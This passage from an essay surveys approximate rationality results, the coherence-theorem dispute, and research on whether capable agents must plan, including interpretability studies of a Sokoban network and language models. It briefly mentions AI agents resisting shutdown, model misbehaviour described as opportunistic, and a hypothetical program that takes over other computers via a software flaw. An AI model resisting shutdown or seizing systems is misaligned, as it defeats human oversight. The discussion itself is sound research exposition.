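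In a large committee whose members judge P and Q at random, about 50% vote yes on each and about 75% vote yes on the third question. The committee therefore almost always uses the "both" part of the rule for P and Q and the "either" part for the third question, and the resulting answers are consistent. Yet the rule disagrees with the nearest dictator about a quarter of the time.

Stability holds again if the exactly consistent rules may also differ from question to question. Alekseev and Filmus prove this for every such set of questions, though the bound from their general proof is far too weak to use. *Classification aggregation* (2026) applies a version of their theorem to committees that sort objects into categories. Applying it first required a complete list of the exactly consistent rules, as Mossel's proof did.

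### Wasted money

Economists who study individuals often have only a record of purchases. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximizing some increasing utility function exactly when the purchases reveal no cycle of preferences.

Suppose a shopper spends £20 a week on fruit. In the first week, a bag of apples costs £2 and a bag of bananas £1, and she buys 8 bags of apples and 4 of bananas. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 6 bags of apples and 7 of bananas. She could have bought the second basket in the first week for £19, and the first basket in the second week for £16. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for less than she spent, so no increasing utility function fits her choices.

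Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradiction disappears. If we pretend she had only £19 each week, the second basket no longer cost less than her budget in the first week, so the index is 19/20 = 0.95. There is therefore a utility function for which no basket costing less than 95% of her budget would have been better than the one she chose.

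The index therefore bounds how much money she wastes, but because of near-ties it doesn't bound how far her basket is from the best one.

The index also misses violations of expected utility. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads costs 60p, and a ticket that pays £1 on tails costs 40p. Someone buys 60 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets for £52. Buying 40 heads tickets and 60 tails tickets would have given the same even chance of £60 or £40 for £48. No expected-utility maximizer who likes money would make this purchase, but a single purchase can't reveal a circle, so the index is 1, its perfect value.

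Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, propose a measure that detects this. It is the smallest e for which expected utility fits all the choices after we change the odds in each by a factor of at most 1 + e. The ticket buyer acts as if heads had a probability of at least 60%, which means odds of 1.5 instead of 1, so e is 0.5. Changing utilities or prices instead of beliefs gives the same e. They prove that a condition on prices and quantities holds exactly when the choices are within e of expected utility, so this measure, unlike Afriat's, bounds the distance to an expected-utility maximizer. But the measure assumes risk aversion, so a perfect expected-utility maximizer who enjoys gambling could get a bad score.

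They applied the measure to three experiments with over 1,000 participants each. Many participants had an Afriat index close to 1 but differed widely in how closely their choices fit expected utility. The fit tended to be closer for younger people, people in work and people with higher cognitive ability.

### Random rankings

People don't always make the same choice when they face the same options twice. In a *random utility* model, a person draws a ranking at random each time and takes the highest-ranked option available. This is one way to make Kwa's idea of a noisy utility maximizer precise. Nascimento's *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2023) gives a complete stability theorem for this model.

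Nascimento uses an example with four options. When choosing from any two options, or from all four, a person picks each with equal probability. When choosing from any three, the person picks the lowest-numbered option with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 30%. No random utility model fits these probabilities exactly. Option 1 would have to be the best of {1, 2, 3} in 40% of rankings and the best of {1, 2, 4} in 40%. It is the best of both sets only when it is the best of all four, which happens in 25% of rankings, so it would be the best of at least one set in 55%. Option 1 ranks above option 2 in all of those rankings, but the person's choices between the two require it to do so in only 50%.

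A scoring game shows how large the violation is. The game gives one point for choosing option 1 from {1, 2, 3}, one for choosing it from {1, 2, 4}, one for choosing option 2 from {1, 2}, and one for choosing anything but option 1 from all four. No fixed ranking scores more than 2, but this person averages 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.05. Nascimento proves that choice probabilities are within a total distance ε of a random utility model exactly when, in every game with points between 0 and 1, their average score exceeds the best ranking's score by at most ε/2. The excess of 0.05 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.1. The distance is exactly 0.1, because raising option 1's chance among all four options to 30% and lowering option 4's to 20% makes the probabilities fit a random utility model.

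There are infinitely many such games, but a finite list of inequalities also characterizes random utility. Nascimento notes that Hoffman's theorem then bounds the distance by a constant times the total violation of those inequalities.

However, being close to a random utility model is a weak form of rationality. A person who always chooses at random fits one perfectly, with all rankings equally likely, but doesn't come close to maximizing any particular utility function.

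### Guaranteed losses

The same mathematics applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent names a price for each of several bets and will buy or sell at that price. By de Finetti's coherence theorem (explained in SIPTA's *Decision Theory for IPs*, 2007), the agent is safe from a guaranteed loss if and only if its prices are expected values under some probability distribution. If an agent pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry, it spends £1.10 and gets back £1, losing 10p whatever the weather.

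The guaranteed loss here is 10p, but it would be £10 with a hundred times as many tickets. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane therefore define a degree of incoherence by dividing the guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets, and the result depends on which measure they use. Nascimento limits the stake to one ticket of each kind and proves that the largest guaranteed loss is at most ε exactly when the prices are within a total distance ε of coherent ones. The agent's prices add up to £1.10, so the total distance is 10p, equal to the loss. If we instead limit the total stake to one ticket, the largest guaranteed loss is 5p, which is the smallest the larger of the two price errors can be.

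With either limit, the degree of incoherence bounds the distance to a coherent agent, with a constant of 1, but not the distance to the truth. Prices of 90p for a bet on rain and 10p for a bet on dry weather are coherent even in a desert. However, Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have shown that certain ways of reducing incoherence always make an agent's beliefs more accurate.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

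Writers on AI risk have often relied on the coherence theorems that Wentworth counted among the selection theorems. They take these theorems to show that only agents that act like expected-utility maximizers reliably avoid dominated strategies (ones that are worse than some available alternative). Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, assume that preferences are complete and don't show that incomplete preferences would harm an agent.

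Suppose a traveller prefers a beach holiday with a £100 voucher to the same holiday without one, but has no preference between a mountain holiday and either of these. (This isn't indifference, because an indifferent traveller would choose the mountain holiday over the plain beach holiday if the mountain holiday were a pound cheaper.) The traveller might swap the beach holiday with the voucher for the mountain holiday, then swap that for the plain beach holiday, and so lose £100. The traveller can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. This traveller then avoids dominated strategies but still has incomplete preferences, which no utility function can represent. If the deficit is what an agent loses by pursuing dominated strategies, the traveller's deficit is zero, so the exact theorem is false and can't be the basis for an approximate one. *Let's look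 for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic objected that, by the same reasoning, there are no voting impossibility theorems, since people can dispute Arrow's assumptions too. Thornley answered that the article defines "coherence theorem" as earlier authors had. The critic is right that a theorem remains a theorem when its assumptions are debatable, but the dispute here is over the completeness assumption. Thornley also hopes to use incomplete preferences to design useful agents that don't resist being shut down.

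Something close to the disputed claim is true if each outcome already has a numerical utility. Suppose there are finitely many possible states of the world, and no available strategy, including random ones, beats the agent's by more than ε in every state. Then, by the minimax theorem, the agent's strategy is within ε of the best expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. For example, suppose an umbrella has utility 0.6 and a raincoat 0.55 in any weather, while taking neither has utility 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The raincoat is always 0.05 worse than the umbrella, and it is also within 0.05 of optimal for someone who thinks the chance of rain is 40%. The theorem takes the utilities as given, so it doesn't apply to the traveller.

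## Whether near-optimal behaviour requires planning

A system with a good memory and consistent preferences may still not plan its actions. An observer may be able to compute a world model from the system's policy even if the system doesn't store one, and a system may store a world model without searching over it to choose its actions. The recovery theorems establish only that an observer can compute the model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

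An agent could bet on whether at most k of 50 attempts will succeed, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, by looking up its answers in a list. The list has an entry for each k from 0 to 50. The first 15 entries are "high" and the other 36 are "low". An observer can recover the success probability from these answers by computing 15/50 = 0.3. But the list contains no probabilities, and the agent predicts nothing when it looks up an entry.

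A second program replaces the list with the number 15 and the rule "bet low if k is at least 15". It stores something very like a transition probability, but it still doesn't search. A planner would store 0.3, calculate the chance of winning each bet and choose the better one. All three programs make the same choices, so nobody can tell them apart by watching.

### Tables and length limits

A giant lookup table extends the list of bets to everything an agent might face. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* considers a table in which each row pairs a sequence of observations with the next action. For any policy that performs well over a limited time, some table performs equally well. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps needs about 10²⁰ rows. Under Altair's limit on description length, only a compressed version of such a table could qualify.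 If the limit is too low, nothing that qualifies will perform well, so Altair sets it no lower than the length of a policy with agent structure. Testing a finite table in environments for which it has no rows can also exclude it.

An agent that accepts many goals needs rows for each of them. Cifuentes puts the number of goals of depth n at order

2^(2^(n|S||A|)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For three states, two actions and a depth of 2, this is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³. Many of these are the same goal written differently, but the number is still enormous without the duplicates when the depth is greater. Fifty attempts can turn out in 2⁵⁰ ways, and every set of these outcomes is a different goal. That makes 2^(2⁵⁰) goals, a number with more than 300 trillion digits.

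No feasible table covers all of these goals, but few physical agents could even read a typical one, which takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes, to write down. The recovery theorems also need very few of them. If each goal has only two alternatives, there are on the order of 2^(2n|S||A|) goals, or about 17 million in the small example, and the number of goals in Cifuentes' proof grows only in proportion to n.

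The bets in Theorem 1 are equally easy to tabulate. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions and 51 bets on each, so the agent needs 102,000 one-bit answers, which fit in 13 kilobytes. After its first action the agent can move at random, so it doesn't need to plan a route either. A table could therefore pass every test the observer uses.

### Compression without planning

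If an agent succeeds on far more goals than it has room to list, it must calculate its actions from something shorter than a list. A counting argument can't prove more than this. The shorter description need not be a planner, since compressing the list of bets produced a stored number but no search.

Altair gives an example in which compression doesn't even produce a model. On a 10-by-10 grid there are about 6 × 10⁴² mazes without loops, so no table could hold a route through each. But a program that always follows the left-hand wall gets through all of them without a map or a plan. This program is much shorter than a planner, so a length limit doesn't exclude it, though a test that also counted steps would, because the program explores many dead ends. Altair proposes requiring a more diverse class of environments, but nobody has shown how diverse the class must be.

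### Models and plans that can't be separated

Even a system that uses a world model may not keep it in a separate part, although Wentworth's version of the problem requires that separation. Alex Flint replied to *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* with a program that merges modelling and planning. The construction works whenever both use gradient descent, which means making many small improvements.

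Suppose an agent is deciding how many minutes before its train departs to leave home. The ideal is 20 minutes in light traffic and 40 in heavy traffic, and the penalty for a mistake grows with the square of the error. Given the evidence, light traffic has a probability of 75%. An agent with separate parts first works out this probability, then calculates the best plan, which is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 minutes.

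Flint's agent starts with any plan, such as 60 minutes. It repeatedly picks one of the two traffic models at random, scores it against the evidence, and moves the plan a little towards that model's ideal, with a step proportional to the score. At equal distances, the steps towards 20 minutes are three times as large as the steps towards 40, so the steps balance at 25 minutes. If the steps shrink over time, the plan settles there. The agent stores the evidence and its current plan, but never its overall belief about the traffic. Flint points out that someone with only the machine code might find it very difficult to tell the modelling from the planning.

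This agent still uses models of traffic to improve its plan, so it is a counterexample to the claim that good agents must have separate parts, but not to the claim that they must use a model somehow. It also wastes computation. With 1,000 possible models, an agent with separate parts can score each model once and reuse the scores, while Flint's agent might score 100,000 random samples before its plan settles. A limit on program length doesn't favour either agent, because their programs are about equally long, but a limit on computation might favour the one with separate parts. Altair's proposed function includes time, but this is how long the policy runs in its environment, not how much it computes before each action.

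Flint gave another example, in which a separate world model and planning process appear as a way of saving time. Every day, a central computer sends out simple robots that resemble the previous day's best performers. This is a slow kind of evolution, and it is hard to say where its world model is. To speed it up, the computer could learn to predict how well a robot design will perform, then search for designs it predicts will do well. The predictor is then clearly a world model, and the search is planning. Flint suspected, though, that separating the two is only one of several ways to organize information for action.

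Wentworth didn't respond to the construction itself, but did answer a related question from Flint, who had asked whether a single system that steers distant parts of the world without a world model or planning would disprove the conjecture. Wentworth replied that it could in principle, but might only show that the problem statement had left out a condition. He said a disproof should show that nothing basically like the claim is true. Flint then suggested a computer set up to take over other computers after 24 hours, using a flaw in their software. Another reader objected that this would work only until someone fixed the flaw, whereas a planner would look for another one.

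### Adding an assumption about structure

Programs with different structures can behave identically, so a proof that a system has a certain structure needs a premise about how the system is built as well as one about its behaviour. One strategy is to prove first that good performance requires a certain behaviour, and then that any system of a given kind with that behaviour must have a certain structure.

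The theorems that do reach conclusions about internal parts have such a premise, for example the minimal note between Wentworth's two clerks or the separation of the devices in self-testing.

Program length is an attractive premise because it applies to anything that can be stored in a computer file. Very few programs of a given length behave like a planner. If a program does, and is only slightly longer than the planner, it seems likely to be the planner with a few modifications.

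### A candidate theorem

One can turn this intuition into a candidate stability theorem, although none of the works cited here states it in this form. Fix a programming language, an environment and a class of goals, and let L(δ) be the length of the shortest program with regret at most δ. The candidate is that if a program has regret at most δ and a length of at most L(δ) + k bits, then

distance to the nearest program that plans ≤ f(δ, k),

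where f goes to zero as δ and k do. The deficit here has two parts, the regret δ and the excess length k. The corresponding exact theorem would be that all the shortest programs with zero regret plan.

This exact theorem is usually false for a single goal. With 10 states and 4 actions, a table of the best actions for one goal takes 20 bits. A planner needs the 360 transition probabilities, which take 3,600 bits at 10 bits each, and perhaps another 2,000 bits for its planning code. Since the table grows by 20 bits per goal, this planner is shorter only when there are more than 280 goals.

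For an agent that handles every goal up to some large depth, the recovery theorem implies that at least one planner is fairly close in length to the shortest program that does so. The argument is elementary, but it isn't in any of these papers. Any program that satisfies the premise of Theorem 1 can be combined with the observer's recovery procedure, a fixed piece of code with r bits, to print a table of transition probabilities with an error of at most ε. The original program is therefore at most r bits shorter than the shortest program that prints such a table.

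Attaching s bits of planning code to the shortest program that prints a table accurate enough for planning gives a planner with regret at most δ. This planner is longer than the shortest low-regret program by at most r + s bits, plus the bits needed for any extra accuracy in its table. If it needs each probability to be eight times as accurate as the recovered one, that adds about 3 bits per probability. The table must also mark impossible transitions exactly, or the planner might wait forever for something that can't happen. This adds at most one bit per transition. For 10 states and 4 actions, these additions total about 1,480 bits.

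So some planner is nearly as short as possible, if we count an excess of a few thousand bits as small. This doesn't show that every program of similar length plans. For the bets alone, the program that compares k with a stored number is shorter than a planner, because it needs no code for calculating probabilities.

The argument also ignores running time. The shortest planning code probably tries every policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are about 10⁶⁰ policies even if we count only those without memory, which is too many to try. A real system needs faster code, which may be longer and may rely on rules of thumb instead of search. A theorem about real systems would therefore have to limit both code length and running time.

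Nobody could check the premise directly either, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program in every case. Finding one short program with low regret gives only an upper bound on L(δ). But being unable to check the premise doesn't make the theorem false. Wentworth is similarly unconvinced by disproofs based on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Wentworth argues that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs.

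The shortest program probably isn't unique. Flint's agent and the agent with separate parts could be about the same length, as could a planner that searches forwards from the present state and one that searches backwards from the goal. The theorem would then need a list of structures, as in the hypergraph problem that has two structures, and every structure on the list would have to plan.

### Distances between programs

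The candidate theorem also needs a distance between programs. Counting the characters that differ would not work, because renaming every variable changes much of a program's text without changing how it works, while reversing one inequality can make a planner choose the worst action instead of the best.

The distance between two programs could also be the length of the shortest instructions for turning one into the other. With this distance, part of the candidate theorem is true. Take a finite list of inputs, and consider all programs that behave identically on them and are at most k bits longer than the shortest such program. Levin's coding theorem, a standard result about program length, implies that there are at most a constant times 2ᵏ of these programs. Instructions for getting from the shortest program to any other therefore only need to give the other program's number in a list, which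 takes about k bits. This is a stability theorem with a linear rate, up to an added constant and a term that grows like log k.

The theorem implies almost nothing about structure, because the distance measures how much information it takes to identify a program, not how the program works. The instructions might be to run the shortest program on every input, list all the programs of a certain length that give the same outputs, and take the 37th. The shortest program might be a planner and the 37th a set of rules of thumb.

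A better distance could come from interventions on internal states. One would match the system's states to those of a planner, then change a state in both. The distance is the share of changes to which they respond differently, under the best available matching. If a planner's stored probability changes from 0.3 to 0.7, the point where it switches answers on the bets with 50 attempts moves from 15 to 35, so 20 answers change at once, whereas changing one entry in the list of bets changes only one answer.

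Richens and colleagues warn that using such tests to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. An agent that adapts correctly whenever someone alters its model already has low regret under interventions, and assuming this is nearly the same as assuming that it has a causal model. The theorem would avoid the circle if interventions appeared only in its conclusion, but its proof would then have to derive how a system responds to tampering from how it performs without any. A planner that keeps two copies of its world model and shuts down whenever they differ would have zero regret without tampering, but it would wrongly shut down if either copy were changed alone. A limit on program length might exclude some designs like this, though the code for the extra copy could be very short.

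The matching needs limits too, because a complicated enough matching could do the planning itself. Richens and colleagues point out a similar problem with methods that read a world model from a network's internal activity, since the model could be in the agent, in the tool used to read it, or partly in each.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence that a network can learn to plan without built-in planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned to play by trial and error on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. It had no built-in world model or search procedure. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences,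 and lets them influence its actions.

They looked for plans with linear probes, very simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received only the activity for one square. These probes still did far better than probes given the board itself, which suggests that the network, not the probes, had computed the plans.

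Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they altered. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect in 28% to 34%. In similar levels with a short and a long route for a box, the rates were 56% to 81% for the probes' patterns and 4% to 32% for random ones.

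The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Some of it comes from examples in which a plan starts with an obvious route, the route turns out to be blocked, and the plan changes. The plans also became more accurate when the player had to wait five steps before moving. During training, the network began to solve extra levels after such a wait at about the same time as the probes began to find well-formed plans.

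*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network plans. Certain channels in its memory record the direction in which it will push a box from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend the path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the path meets an obstacle, the network produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge.

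This network therefore stores part of a transition model and searches with it, using the same connections for both. That counts as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition, but it probably doesn't meet Wentworth's requirement that the world model and the search be separate parts. So a theorem asserting that the parts are separate may be false even for systems that plan.

The experiments also don't show that good play requires planning. The network's design may have encouraged planning, since its memory is a grid that matches the board and the network updates it three times before each move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network and in another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

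### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it may choose a later word in advance, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that reading a future token from the model's internal activity isn't enough to show planning, because it reveals at most a goal, not reasoning about how to reach it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests for planning by intervening on the model's internal features, and counts a feature as planning for a future word only if it encodes that word and influences the text leading up to it.

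*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that many models hold information at a line break that would be suitable for planning the next line, but don't use it. Experiments that swap internal activity between runs show that their output depends instead on the last word before the break. This was true of every Qwen3 model with up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model with up to 70 billion. Probing alone would have wrongly suggested that these models were following a plan.

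*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (March 2026) proposes that language models can be very capable without much agent structure. It describes a model as a huge collection of circuits that each perform a calculation in a few successive steps. The circuits overlap in the same parameters, and each can use the results of others. The author's very speculative guess is that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. This would be compression without planning, because the model stores a great many procedures in little space instead of one general planner.

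The main evidence is the author's impression of how models behaved in early 2026. Models often tried one strategy after another and less often used details of a failure to form a complicated new strategy. Their misbehaviour also looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. The author admits that written reasoning complicates this account, because it allows far more successive steps, and hasn't worked out how much this changes.

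The author also suspects that passing information through single tokens, at roughly 10 bits each, makes general-purpose search difficult. Readers objected that a model can also use its internal activity from earlier tokens, which holds much more information. A more fundamental objection is that simple circuits can be combined into almost any program, so a system made of them can still plan. The Sokoban network, for example, builds its plans by repeating small local steps. The proposal may fairly describe the parts of a language model, but it doesn't establish that the whole system lacks a planner.

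### How much planning performance requires

Even when a system is known to plan, its success rate reveals little about how much planning it needs. Many robot controllers plan by generating random sequences of actions, using a world model to predict where each leads, then generating new sequences similar to the best ones and repeating the process. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reduced the number of sequences that such planners consider. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, one planner succeeded 96% of the time whether it considered 9,000 sequences per decision or 2,400, though the two versions took different actions to reach the goal.

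Across systems and tasks, the reduced budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the original. On a task with a cube, the planner from the block-pushing example succeeded 100% of the time with 3.3% of its budget and 98% with all of it. This planner has learned to propose actions directly from the goal, so search only refines them. A bound on regret therefore can't imply a minimum amount of search unless the theorem also assumes a limit on what the system has learned beforehand.

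An accurate model and a search procedure don't guarantee good performance. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced a planner's learned world model with the true dynamics of the environment, without increasing the number of action sequences it evaluated. Its success rate rose only from 66% to 77% on a cube-pushing task, and fell from 88% to 86% on a task with two rooms. In 127 of the 139 failures on the cube task, none of the sequences it evaluated at either of the two recorded decisions would have reached the goal.

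Gao and colleagues then returned to the learned model and added a network trained on demonstrations to identify promising actions. Success rates rose to 95% with the cube and 99% with the two rooms. So the system with the less accurate world model performed better, because it had learned where to search.
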